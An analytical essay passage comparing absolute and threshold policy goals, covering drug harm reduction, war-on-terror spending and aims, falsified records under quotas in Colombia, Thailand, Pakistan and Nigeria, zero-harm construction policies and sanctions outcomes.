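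If the goal is to end all drug use, harm reduction can look like surrender. A patient who has taken methadone for ten years and holds down a job is a success for harm reduction, but falls short of that goal because methadone is an opioid. In the 1990s, a member of a UN advisory group called harm reduction a "Trojan Horse" for legalization. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs first used the term in a resolution in 2024, which passed by a vote rather than by consensus, although around 100 countries and territories had already adopted the approach in some form.

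The evidence for the medical measures is good. Sordo and colleagues (2017), in the *BMJ*, combined studies of people treated for opioid dependence and found that about 11 in every 1,000 died each year while taking methadone, compared with 36 in every 1,000 after leaving treatment. Part of the gap arises because people who stay in treatment tend to be doing better anyway, but this is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. Portugal decriminalized possession in 2001 while expanding treatment and needle exchange. New HIV diagnoses there among people who inject drugs fell from about 1,000 a year to fewer than 20 by the late 2010s.

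Threshold goals can fail badly too. In 2011 governments promised to halve HIV transmission among people who inject drugs by 2015. Infections rose by a third instead, Bridge and colleagues report, and the next major UN drug declaration did not mention the target. The modest goal did not lead governments to pay for needles and methadone.

Harm reduction also doesn't change the drug supply, which is a serious weakness when the supply becomes more poisonous. British Columbia had more of these services than almost anywhere in North America, yet it recorded more than 2,500 overdose deaths in 2023. Irvine and colleagues (2019) used a model to estimate that naloxone, supervised consumption sites and treatment had prevented about 3,000 deaths there over 21 months in 2016 and 2017, when about 2,200 people died. If that estimate is even roughly right, the services were saving a great many lives even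 though the number of deaths remained very high.

Decriminalization is more disputed. Oregon removed criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs in February 2021 and restored them in September 2024, after deaths and public drug use had increased. Spencer (2023) estimated that the change caused 182 extra deaths in its first year. Zoorob and colleagues (2024) found no effect after accounting for the arrival of fentanyl, which reached Oregon at about the same time. The second analysis is more convincing, because fentanyl had also sharply increased deaths in states that had not decriminalized drugs. But Oregon removed the penalties well before it expanded treatment, so its experience is weak evidence about whether Portugal's combination of decriminalization and treatment would have worked there.

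## Counterterrorism without a stopping point

Unlike the UN's drug targets, President Bush's vow in September 2001 to defeat every terrorist group of global reach had no deadline. Bush warned Americans to expect a lengthy campaign, spoke of "a task that does not end", and said that the campaign's course was unknown but its outcome certain.

The law that authorized the war was narrower than the vow. It allowed force only against those who had carried out or aided the 9/11 attacks, or harboured the people who did (quoted in Coyne, 2021, *Symposium on the War on Terror at Twenty*). But it had no expiry date, and later presidents stretched it to cover groups such as ISIS, which had broken with al-Qaeda and fought against the group.

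### Why some wars don't end

*Defining Endless Wars* (Sterman 2021) argues that a war becomes endless when one side has aims it can't achieve but is in no danger of losing. The war on terror fits this description. The United States could not destroy the jihadist movement, which has no government that could surrender on its members' behalf, but it was in no danger of being defeated by the jihadists or losing territory to them.

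Unlimited aims also make a war harder to end by choice. A government that has promised to destroy a group can't easily negotiate with it, and a president who withdraws while some members survive risks being accused of leaving the job unfinished. Sterman therefore considers troop numbers a poor guide to whether a war is ending. As a candidate, Joe Biden promised to end the "forever wars" but in the next sentence kept the goal of defeating al-Qaeda and ISIS, which a smaller force was no more likely to achieve.

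Some analysts think an endless war is acceptable if it is small enough. They compare it to policing, which never ends either. Sterman answers that even small deployments can escalate, and notes that American troops in Syria and Iraq had already clashed with forces tied to Iran, Russia, Turkey and the Syrian government. The theory has limits as a forecast, though. Sterman concedes that the Cold War seemed endless until it suddenly stopped. Seven months after his paper came out, the United States left Afghanistan without having defeated al-Qaeda, so a government can abandon an unlimited aim if it is willing to take the blame.

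### Rollback or containment

Two monographs from the US Army War College had made similar criticisms much earlier. In *Bounding the Global War on Terrorism*, Record (2003) complained that the administration had merged al-Qaeda, hostile states, weapons proliferators and terrorism itself into a single enemy, and that fighting all of them would be "a hopeless quest for absolute security". He wanted to concentrate on al-Qaeda, its allies and defending American territory, and to deter hostile states instead of invading them.

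*American Grand Strategy After 9/11* (Biddle, 2005) points out that the official target was more modest than the slogan. The government's 2003 strategy aimed to make terrorism "unorganized, localized, nonsponsored, rare" and return it to the "criminal domain". Like Britain's aim, this threshold has no number. Terrorism was already rare in one sense, since even in 2001 more Americans died of peptic ulcers, but nobody could say how much rarer it had to become before the country could stop being at war.

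The broad definition of the enemy helped to rally public support and made the government less likely to overlook an ally of al-Qaeda. But groups like Hamas and the Basque separatists of ETA had local aims and had rarely targeted Americans. Biddle feared that declaring war on all of them would give them a reason to work together.

Biddle thought the government had to choose between two strategies. Rollback meant trying to remove the causes of terrorism through regime change and nation-building in the Middle East, at great cost and with more danger in the short run. Containment meant withdrawing from nation-building and accepting a lasting but smaller risk of a major attack.

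Suppose containment leaves a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic attack every year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one is 39 percent. Suppose rollback raises the yearly chance to 3 percent for ten years and then, if it works, cuts it to 0.1 percent. The chance of at least one attack over 50 years is then 29 percent. If rollback fails and the yearly chance stays at 3 percent, the 50-year chance is 78 percent. On these made-up numbers, rollback is safer than containment only if its chance of working is at least about 79 percent.

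Biddle declined to pick a side because the choice depends on how people weigh present safety against future safety. The choice also depends on whether rollback can succeed, and the insurgency in Iraq was already a bad sign when he wrote.

### Treating 1 percent as certain

In November 2001, the CIA's director briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on a meeting between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney replied that the government had to respond to even a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb as if it were "a certainty".

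If an attack that would cost $500 billion has a 1 percent chance of happening, a $10 billion programme to prevent it has an expected saving of $5 billion, so it loses money. Spending the same amount on flood defences might prevent $30 billion in damage that is almost sure to occur, which is six times the expected saving. But if officials treat the attack as certain, the counterterrorism programme appears to save $500 billion, nearly 17 times as much as the flood defences.

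The doctrine also gives no reason to prioritize a 60 percent threat over a 1 percent threat, and it leaves out the risks of the response. If invading a country had a 2 percent chance of provoking an equally terrible attack, anyone applying the doctrine consistently would have to treat that attack as certain too.

Ordinary arithmetic justifies an expensive response to the very worst threats, even without the doctrine. A 1 percent chance of losing $5 trillion, for example, is an expected loss of $50 billion. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the administration obviously did not treat every 1 percent threat as a certainty. It could not have afforded to, and officials probably used the doctrine more as an argument for things they already wanted to do.

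The Department of Homeland Security made a milder version of the same mistake. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) describes a scoring system that gave each target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one. Officials added these scores when they should have multiplied them. As a result, a target that nobody would ever attack could get 80 points, while a minor one that terrorists were sure to attack might get 50.

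### How many attacks would justify the spending

Mueller and Stewart start from a standard formula:

Benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × reduction in risk

The probability is the hardest part to estimate, so they turn the formula round and ask how many attacks would have to be on the way for the spending to pay for itself:

Break-even attacks per year = yearly cost of security ÷ (losses per attack × reduction in risk)

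By 2009, American governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security and related intelligence than before 9/11. Mueller and Stewart assume that older measures and a more alert public had already halved the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 percent of the original risk. On those assumptions, the new spending breaks even if 1,667 attacks a year, each causing $100 million in losses, would occur without any of these protections ($75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45)).

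| Losses per attack | Example | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A fairly large car bomb | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings, 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 9/11 | 5 every 6 years |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear bomb in a port | 1 every 6 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal | 1 every 30 years |

These are the attacks that would have succeeded without any of the security measures, old or new. The estimate leaves out private spending, airport delays and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which would all raise the numbers.

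The method can also justify spending on a programme. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) applied it to the FBI's counterterrorism work, which cost close to $3 billion a year. If that work reduced the risk by 90 percent, it would pay for itself by dealing with one attack on the scale of 9/11 every 60 years. Federal air marshals and full-body airport scanners together cost nearly as much, and Mueller and Stewart judged that these measures added almost no protection over the alternatives.

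### Deterrence, rare disasters and fear

Mueller and Stewart found 54 cases of Islamist plots or attacks inside the United States in the 12 years or so after 9/11, which killed 19 people in total. A defender of the spending could say that the small number of attacks proves nothing, because security measures may have deterred other attackers. Mueller and Stewart reply that a determined terrorist can always find an unguarded target, and that there were few plots even in the months after 9/11, before most of the new security was in place. This record makes it very hard to believe that the measures deterred 1,667 attacks a year, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that they deterred one enormous attack.

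Terrorism has a fat tail, meaning that extreme attacks are rare but account for much of the total harm. The death toll on 9/11 was nearly six times that of the next largest attack. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) put the chance of at least one attack that large, anywhere in the world since 1968, at 11 to 35 percent, so planners can't dismiss 9/11 as a freak event. But spread over about four decades, even 35 percent is only around 1 percent a year, and the new spending would have to prevent almost one such attack a year to break even.

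The case for the spending therefore depends mainly on nuclear terrorism. Someone who thinks that, without these measures, terrorists would set off a nuclear bomb in Manhattan about once every 30 years should accept the whole $75 billion. But Mueller and Stewart point out that this person should want the money spent specifically on preventing nuclear terrorism, and most of it went elsewhere.

Public fear does harm too, and the estimates already include some of that harm. Of the estimated $200 billion in losses from 9/11, lives account for $20 billion and physical damage for $30 billion. Most of the rest is lost economic output, partly because people stopped flying. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested that lives lost to terrorism should count double, but this would raise the total for 9/11 by only 10 percent. Fear also doesn't always follow an attack. The 2009 shooting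 at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, killed 13 people and had little wider economic effect.

Anderson (2008), in *The Assumptions Behind the Assumptions in the War on Terror*, raises a more basic objection to this way of thinking. Mueller compared deaths from terrorism with deaths from lightning and peanut allergies. Anderson replies that people regard deliberate killing as morally different from an accident, and that criminal justice would also look wasteful if we judged it only by deaths prevented. He adds that an opportunity cost is real only if the money could actually have gone to the alternative.

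These are good reasons to spend more per death on terrorism than on lightning, but they don't show how much more. If one London-sized attack a year would have happened without any security, each dollar of the new spending bought about three cents of benefit. For the spending to break even, people would have to consider the harm more than 30 times as bad as estimated.

### Spending and results

Mueller and Stewart put the extra cost of domestic security from 2001 to 2011 at about $1.1 trillion, including $417 billion in indirect costs such as airport delays. The Department of Homeland Security's budget rose from $19.5 billion in 2002 to more than $50.5 billion in 2020, Coyne reports, and its staff grew from 180,000 to over 240,000. In 2021 Brown University's Costs of War project estimated that the total cost of the wars was about $8 trillion, including future care for veterans, and that the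 violence had directly killed around 900,000 people.

The absolute goal clearly came with a great deal of money, though after 9/11 almost any goal would have.

The global results look poor. In 2018 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that there were between 100,000 and 230,000 jihadist fighters. The high estimate was nearly four times the equivalent for 2001. Many of these fighters were in civil wars in Syria and Afghanistan and had no plans to attack the United States. Coyne cites Erik Goepner's finding that average yearly deaths from terrorism worldwide were 72 percent higher in the 13 years after 9/11 than in the 13 years before. Annual deaths reached a record 43,512 in 2014.

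Ending in 2014 makes the record look worse than it is, because ISIS overran much of Iraq and Syria that year. By 2019, terrorism deaths had fallen by more than half, according to the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database.

Goepner also found that each additional $1 billion and 1,000 troops was associated with 19 more terrorist attacks worldwide. Countries where the United States carried out drone strikes had 395 more attacks a year than other countries. But the United States sends drones to places that already have terrorists, so the correlation doesn't establish that the strikes caused more attacks. The argument that American intervention increased terrorism is much stronger for Iraq, where suicide bombings were almost unknown before the 2003 invasion and the local branch of al-Qaeda later grew into ISIS.

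Jihadists killed 107 people inside the United States in the 20 years after 9/11, according to the think tank New America. Almost half of them died in a 2016 shooting at an Orlando nightclub. In the 25 years since 9/11, no attack in the country has approached its scale.

How much credit policy deserves for this depends on how likely another such attack was without new measures. If the chance was 1 percent a year, there was a 78 percent chance of going 25 years without one, so the quiet years would be very weak evidence that the policy worked. If the chance was 20 percent a year, as many officials might have guessed in late 2001, the chance of 25 quiet years by luck was less than half a percent. Believers in the policy and sceptics can therefore both think the same record supports their view.

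Some narrower claims are easier to defend. The invasion of Afghanistan destroyed the camps where al-Qaeda trained and planned. Record wrote in 2003 that nearly every other American success against the group had come from good intelligence and luck. Passengers and crew stopped the shoe bomber in 2001 and the underwear bomber in 2009, and a street vendor reported the smoking car in Times Square in 2010. Michael Sheehan, a former head of counterterrorism for the New York police, said the big successes owed little to the new programmes. Anderson is more generous, and suggests that a messy collection of overlapping measures may protect people even if nobody can show which of them worked.

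### What zero failures does to an agency

The war on terrorism originally aimed to prevent another catastrophe like 9/11. In *Is this How to Win the “War on Terrorism”?*, Cronin describes how this aim grew into preventing any attack on American interests anywhere, and notes that countries often enlarge their aims to justify what they have already sacrificed in a long war. Chayes (2013), who worked in the Pentagon in 2010 and 2011, recalls in *Blinded by the War on Terrorism* that many officials there believed the president wanted them to reduce the risk of an attack on American soil to zero, although the order was only implied.

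Under that expectation, an official may lose their career for dismissing a tip that turns out to be real but loses nothing by spending a week on a false one, so everyone has a reason to pass everything on. According to Mueller and Stewart, the FBI was following up more than 5,000 terrorism tips a day. Cronin reports that intelligence analysts were writing some 50,000 reports a year, more than anyone could absorb. Serious warnings are easier to miss among so many tips and reports.

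The FBI's other work suffered. In 2002 a federal prosecutor told Chayes that it was "a great time to be a white-collar criminal", because most of the prosecutor's FBI investigators had moved to terrorism cases. That is only an anecdote, but the Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had opened about 45 percent fewer criminal cases in 2004 than in 2000. Moving agents after 9/11 was reasonable, and a threshold goal would have required some of it, but a goal of zero gives managers no point at which to move them back.

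Chayes also watched intelligence officers focus so much on finding and killing individuals that they neglected how terrorist groups raised money and were changing, and why people joined them.

Chayes and Cronin argue that a goal of zero attacks makes terrorism easier, because any successful attack then counts as a victory for the terrorists. Under that goal, two amateurs with pressure-cooker bombs could defeat a superpower's policy, as happened at the Boston Marathon in 2013.

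Politicians have their own reasons to keep the goal. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows's point that nobody can prove a supporter of more security wrong, because the supporter can credit the measures if no attack comes and call for more if one does. But voters may be more forgiving than politicians expect. After a bombing killed 241 American troops in Lebanon in 1983, President Reagan withdrew the rest and easily won re-election the next year. Britain seemed to face a greater threat from terrorism at home than the United States did, yet it spent proportionately less than half as much on domestic security, with no obvious political penalty.

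### Good enough

The political scientist Daniel Byman proposed a threshold goal in *The Good Enough Doctrine* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2021). He argued that the United States should accept that jihadist groups will survive abroad and should try to keep attacks at home rare and small. Intelligence cooperation, occasional strikes and good domestic security could achieve this without large wars. He thought American policy had already moved most of the way toward this approach.

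Opponents reply that tolerating terrorism leads to more of it. Bush said in 2001 that terrorism left unanswered could threaten the stability of legitimate governments. There is some evidence for this view. Bin Laden cited the American withdrawals from Lebanon in the 1980s and Somalia in the 1990s as proof that the United States was weak. The withdrawal from Lebanon did not hurt Reagan with voters, but it may have encouraged al-Qaeda, an effect that a break-even analysis leaves out. Before 2001 the United States had also largely left al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan alone, apart from missile strikes in 1998.

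This is a strong argument against ignoring a group that is preparing large attacks, but a much weaker one against Byman's proposal, which would keep attacking such groups. Bin Laden's writings also support the other side because, as Chayes points out, he hoped to provoke the United States into a ruinous overreaction.

"Good enough" has no stopping rule either, which is a more awkward problem for it. Like disease control, it commits a government to indefinite effort, and people who live where the strikes happen suffer much of the harm. In *Effects and sideeffects*, Crawford describes an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 on a vehicle that officials believed was full of explosives. The vehicle was carrying water, and the strike killed only civilians, seven of them children. Crawford thinks such mistakes are a foreseeable result of preventive strikes and would rely on police work,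 sanctions and diplomacy instead.

Britain has kept its looser aim of reducing the risk. American aims are mixed. After an ISIS supporter killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, the government did not start a new war, which is roughly what Byman would want. But the American-led coalition against ISIS still officially aims for the group's "enduring defeat", and within weeks of the attack the new administration began adding drug cartels to the list of terrorist organizations. In December 2025 Congress repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war against Iraq but left the 2001 law in force, with no expiry date.

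## Quotas, body counts and falsified records

An order to eliminate an insurgency or a disease is too broad to give to a single soldier or vaccinator, so managers usually turn it into a numerical target, such as guerrillas killed, names crossed off a list or children vaccinated. Once pay, promotion or punishment depends on that number, some people will find ways to meet the target without achieving the result it was meant to measure.

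A worker who has missed a target can admit it or hide it. If the worker cares only about the consequences, hiding pays when:

Penalty for admitting the miss > chance of getting caught × penalty for lying

Suppose a vaccinator has to reach 50 children and loses a $20 bonus for falling short. The fine for a false record is $100, and supervisors catch one false record in ten. Lying then costs $10 on average, which is less than the lost bonus. To make honesty the better choice, supervisors would have to catch more than one false record in five, or raise the fine above $200.

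Now suppose each child has a 6 percent chance of being away from home. If the target is 90 percent, a vaccinator can miss five children without penalty, and only about 8 percent of vaccinators will miss more. If the target is every child, about 95 percent of vaccinators will fall short and lose $20 unless they lie. The stricter target gives nearly every vaccinator a reason to falsify records, even though the bonus, the fine and the children are the same.

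A goal of zero may also reduce the chance of getting caught lying, because supervisors who must report success have little reason to look for failures. But the model overstates the problem in one way, since many people won't lie even when they would benefit. It also predicts no lying if managers set a goal of zero but don't punish anyone for missing it.

### Colombia's "false positives"

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002 on a promise to defeat the country's left-wing guerrillas. Over the next six years, soldiers killed thousands of civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these victims "false positives". In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court created under the 2016 peace agreement, reported at least 6,402 such victims from 2002 to 2008.

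*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes the rewards behind the killings. A secret army directive of 2005 offered money for killing or capturing members of armed groups. The money was meant for informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers. It capped the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters, and officers could justify a killing with intelligence they gathered afterwards. Other rewards were informal. One soldier told a UN investigator that a killing earned his unit 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to earn time off before major holidays.

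Some of the cover-ups were careless: photographs showed one supposed guerrilla with his boots on the wrong feet. But the UN investigator reported that as many as 98.5 percent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished. A 1.5 percent chance of ten years in prison is still an expected 55 days, which should have deterred a soldier from killing for 15 days' leave. Soldiers must have thought the real risk was close to zero, or had more than leave at stake. One colonel who confessed to 57 false positives said that those who missed their killing quota were forced out or moved.

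To test whether the incentives mattered, Acemoglu and colleagues compared 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. They expected more false positives where colonels commanded the local brigades, because promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career. They also expected more where local courts were weak, measuring weakness by the share of complaints about public servants that concerned judicial officials. Both predictions held while the rewards were in force, but not in the year before or the year after.

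The averages below are per municipality per year:

| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 (rewards in force) | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed as false positives | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Rebels killed by government forces | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |
| Guerrilla attacks | 0.957 | 0.325 | 0.220 |

Genuine combat deaths fell as false positives rose, which suggests that the false positives were not accidents of heavier fighting. Guerrilla attacks also fell, but the policy may not have been the cause. The army nearly tripled in size during the decade, security did not improve noticeably more where colonels were in charge, and attacks continued to decline after the rewards ended.

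The estimated effects of colonels and courts are modest. There would have been about 6.5 percent fewer false positives with generals in command everywhere, and about 10 percent fewer with the best courts everywhere. The rewards probably explain much more of the ninefold rise in deaths, but the study can't separate their effect from that of everything else that changed across Colombia in 2003. Acemoglu and colleagues say that their estimates do not prove causation.

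They also found that the courts got worse where more colonels were in charge. This fits the model, because an officer who profits from false reports has a reason to weaken anyone who might check them.

The killings fell sharply after 2008, when the press revealed that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá. The government changed the reward rules, dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors. These changes reduced the reward for lying and raised the risk of punishment at the same time, so nobody can say which mattered more.

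### Thailand's blacklists

In early 2003 Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra gave Thai officials three months to rid the country of drugs. Local officials had drawn up blacklists of suspected dealers, and the Interior Ministry gave each province targets for shrinking its list. A name could come off if the person surrendered, went to jail or died. Governors and police chiefs who missed their targets risked losing their posts.

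More than 2,000 people were killed in the first three months. The police admitted to only a few dozen of the killings, which they said were in self-defence, and blamed the rest on dealers silencing each other. In 2007 an official committee under a former attorney general, Kanit na Nakorn, counted 2,819 people killed from February to April 2003. It linked 1,370 of the deaths to drug dealing and 878 to other causes, and found no apparent reason for the remaining 571. So about half of the victims may have had nothing to do with drugs.

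The committee's figures need some caution because the government that appointed it had taken office after a coup against Thaksin, and the total probably includes some ordinary murders. But the blacklists would have been dangerous even with honest officials, because nobody had tested the accusations in court and suspects who were killed could not dispute them.

The Philippines repeated much of this after 2016, when Rodrigo Duterte became president on a promise to end the drug trade within months. One police officer told Amnesty International that headquarters secretly paid $161 to $302 for each suspect killed in an operation and nothing for an arrest. If that is true, the payments gave police a reason to shoot people they could have arrested.

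### Vaccinations that never happened

During polio campaigns in Pakistan, vaccinators mark each vaccinated child's fingernail with indelible ink. Survey teams later check a sample of children, and an area passes if at least 90 percent have the mark. Mbaeyi, Baig and colleagues (2023), in the CDC report *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*, warn that these surveys may overestimate coverage because some vaccinators mark children without vaccinating them. Even independent surveyors rely on marks that the vaccinators made.

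The next year's report showed that a good survey result can mean little. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Mbaeyi, ul Haq and colleagues, 2024) found that 82 to 89 percent of local areas passed the survey in June 2024, depending on the province. Yet 22 percent of sewage samples from the first half of that year contained wild poliovirus, up from 5 percent in 2023.

Fake marks are only one possible reason for this gap, and neither report estimates how common they are. In January 2024, insecurity kept vaccinators away from as many as 706,613 children in the south of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province. Vaccinated children may also have spread some of the virus, because the injected vaccine protects against paralysis but doesn't stop transmission.

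The evidence from Nigeria is more direct, because vaccinators there admitted to forgery. *Examining corruption risks in the procurement and distribution of COVID-19 vaccines* (Onwujekwe, Orjiakor and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 40 officials, health workers and members of the public in two southern states. Vaccinators earned more for each person they recorded. One said "We will definitely forge the data" when describing a target of 20 or more people a day when few wanted the vaccine.

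Some vaccinators invented names and phone numbers. Others went from house to house in villages, collecting real ones. In towns, vaccinators gave vaccination cards to people who wanted to travel but didn't want the injection, sometimes for a bribe.

To catch falsified vaccination records, officials required local teams to return their empty vials before getting more vaccine. The numbers of doses, cards and electronic records also had to match. But a vaccinator could pass these checks without vaccinating anyone, by throwing away a dose, handing over a card and entering a name.

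Phone calls would have been a better check. If 4 of a vaccinator's 20 records are false, a supervisor who calls 5 of the people at random has a 72 percent chance of finding at least one false record. An official in one state said that staff sometimes called and found people who had never been to the state where they had supposedly received the vaccine. But the staff rarely called, and they submitted data they knew might be false. Their superiors wanted the state to lead the national rankings, and one gave prizes to the best-performing districts.

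The forty interviews show that the people who could have checked Nigeria's vaccination data also benefited from high numbers, but they can't show how much of the data was false.

### Zero accidents on building sites

Many large British construction companies have policies with names like "Zero Harm" or "Target Zero". Sherratt (2014) suggests in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry* that these policies may inspire some workers but alienate others who think zero is impossible in dangerous work.

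*UK construction safety* (Sherratt and Dainty, 2017) is the closest thing to a test of zero policies. It compared four years of accident records for companies with and without a zero policy, and found that serious accidents were slightly more likely at companies with one. According to Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), the nine companies with zero policies had 7 deaths or serious injuries per £1 billion of turnover, and the 11 without had 6.

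This is very weak evidence that zero policies cause accidents, and Sherratt and Dainty themselves urged caution. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven, based on those rounded figures. Turnover is also a crude measure of danger, since some companies do riskier work than others.

Neucom, an accident-investigation consultancy that favours a commitment to zero, objects that the study classified companies by their websites, which don't show what happened on site. One safety director had told a magazine that their company's policy was "a form of window dressing for clients". The objection is fair, but Neucom also argues that one company with three deaths should have been counted among those without a zero policy, because its safety management was too poor for its policy to have been real. If a company stops counting as a zero company once people die there, zero policies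 will look good whether or not they prevent deaths.

Supporters of zero policies also say that zero is a journey and not a target. In *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, Sherratt and Dainty ask why the policies then have zero in their name. They add that nobody has shown that such policies help, and they want more caution until it is clear that the policies don't discourage people from reporting accidents.

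Their study couldn't settle that question, because it relied on injuries that companies report to the regulator. If zero policies lead people to hide injuries, companies that have them are more dangerous than they look. A better test would compare minor injuries with deaths, which are harder to hide. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) made a similar comparison for Finnish construction and found that deaths tended to be lower when reported non-fatal accidents were higher. Hidden injuries could explain that pattern, but so could other things.

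### How much of this is due to zero

Much of the damage came from paying or promoting people by a count, which can happen under any goal. Nigeria's official COVID target was to vaccinate 70 percent of eligible people, not all of them. The United States fought a limited war in Vietnam, but Acemoglu and colleagues cite accounts of officers who needed a high body count for promotion and soldiers who counted dead civilians as enemy fighters.

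An absolute goal doesn't have to become a quota. Sweden's Vision Zero gives no authority its own target and puts much of the responsibility on the people who design roads and vehicles. Officials would also struggle to hide a road death.

Acemoglu and colleagues note that stronger incentives have generally improved the work of public servants in developing countries when that work was also monitored in some other way. They quote the economist Canice Prendergast's warning against paying for performance when the same person diagnoses a problem and cures it. Colombian soldiers did both, since they decided which people were guerrillas and were then rewarded for killing them.

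There is strong evidence against unchecked quotas, but little evidence that a goal of zero causes falsification by itself. A goal of zero probably makes a bad quota worse, because it leaves more people with a failure to hide. Urgency may matter as much as the goal itself. Thai officials had three months to rid the country of drugs, which no country has ever done, and a threshold above zero with the same deadline might have been nearly as deadly.

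### Checking the count and protecting honest reports

The most reliable checks use evidence that the people under pressure can't alter. Sewage sampling is a good example, because faking a vaccination record doesn't remove virus from the sewers. In 2023 a sample from Karachi contained a poliovirus so different from any known relative that it must have been spreading unnoticed for a long time. Pakistan's system for finding paralysed children had missed it, although in 2022 that system detected paralysis from other causes at more than nine times the rate WHO requires.

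A positive sewage sample can show that the official account is wrong, but it can't identify which vaccinator lied, so it does little to deter individuals from falsifying records. A household survey can trace missed children to a particular team, but parents may misremember which vaccines their children received. Programmes need both, and the people who run the checks shouldn't gain from a good result.

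No-blame reporting instead reduces the penalty for admitting a mistake. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so they send their reports to NASA, which removes their names. Denmark gave its air traffic controllers similar protection in 2001, and they filed more than 900 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before.

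Reports of incidents from Danish air traffic controllers rose 60-fold because controllers were admitting errors they had previously kept quiet, not because flying had become 60 times more dangerous. Their managers could learn from these errors. A manager with a target of zero reported incidents would have had to treat the increase as a disaster. AI companies that have to report their own failures could face the same difficulty.

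Voluntary reports can't show how often errors happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported. No-blame schemes also rightly exclude deliberate crimes, so they would not have helped prevent the killings in Colombia. The government there had to stop rewarding body counts and prosecute the people responsible for the killings.

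## All-or-nothing demands in sanctions and arms control

A government can vaccinate its own children, but it can't dismantle another country's weapons without an invasion or an agreement. If it wants an agreement, its goal becomes a demand. A larger demand is worth more if the other side accepts it, but acceptance is less likely. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes this trade-off for a state deciding how much territory to grab. The more it takes, the more it gains if its rival gives in, but the greater the risk of war.

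Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival would scrap half of its 100 missiles under pressure, but only a 5 percent chance that it would scrap them all. The larger demand makes sense only if complete disarmament is worth more than ten times as much as removing 50 missiles. That could be true if a single missile could destroy a capital city, but it isn't true of most weapons. A negotiator can open with the larger demand and settle for less, though this is harder for a leader who has promised voters complete disarmament.

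Some demands are so large that no threat will work. As Pauly (2025) writes in *The Art of Coercion*, "Targets do not commit suicide for fear of death." A government that expects to lose power if it complies has little reason to do so.

Pauly's main argument is that a target also has to believe it will escape punishment if it gives in, and that the steps that make a threat more convincing, such as building up forces or adding sanctions, make this harder to believe. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. All-or-nothing demands probably make it worse, because a country that meets nine demands out of ten may face the same sanctions as one that meets none. Similarly, if robbery carried the death penalty, a robber would have little to lose by killing the witness.

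### When a limited deal is not enough

A limited deal is worth much less if the other side won't keep it. Reiter (2010) argues in *How Wars End* that a state may fight on for total victory, despite further losses, if it expects its enemy to use a settlement to prepare another attack. After total victory, the winner can prevent that attack by occupying the enemy's country or replacing its government.

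Suppose a limited peace is worth 70 to a state if the enemy keeps it and −50 if the enemy breaks it, while total victory is worth 20 after subtracting the cost of winning. The limited peace is then better only if the enemy is at least 58 percent likely to keep it.

By Reiter's count, about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 ended in conquest or a change of regime imposed by the winner. Slantchev, in a review of Reiter's book, considers that count generous and asks why most wars stay limited if only total victory reliably removes distrust. Reiter answers that a state may settle for less because it loses hope of winning or fears that the costs will rise sharply. It may also settle because it has captured territory that makes another attack harder, or found a third party to guarantee the peace. Such territory or guarantees can make a limited deal safer, as inspectors can for an arms control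 agreement.

Reiter worries that the enemy will break its promise. A demand for zero weapons may ease that problem, because a disarmed country has less to cheat with. But it makes Pauly's worry, that the side making threats will break its own promise, more serious, because the disarmed country has given up its protection.

### Sanctions for large and small goals

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, studied 174 cases of sanctions from 1914 to 2000. Some cases had more than one goal or target, so there are 204 results:

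| Goal | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratization | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All goals | 70 | 204 | 34% |

Modest goals did better even though governments rarely sought international help with them. If the cases are independent, a gap this large between modest goals and all other goals would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

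But ambitious goals and absolute goals are different. Freeing a political prisoner was classed as a modest goal, even though a prisoner is either free or not. Sanctions did worst at stopping minor military adventures, a much smaller demand than regime change. These results are therefore better evidence that success depends on how much the target would lose by complying than that it depends on whether the demand leaves room for compromise.

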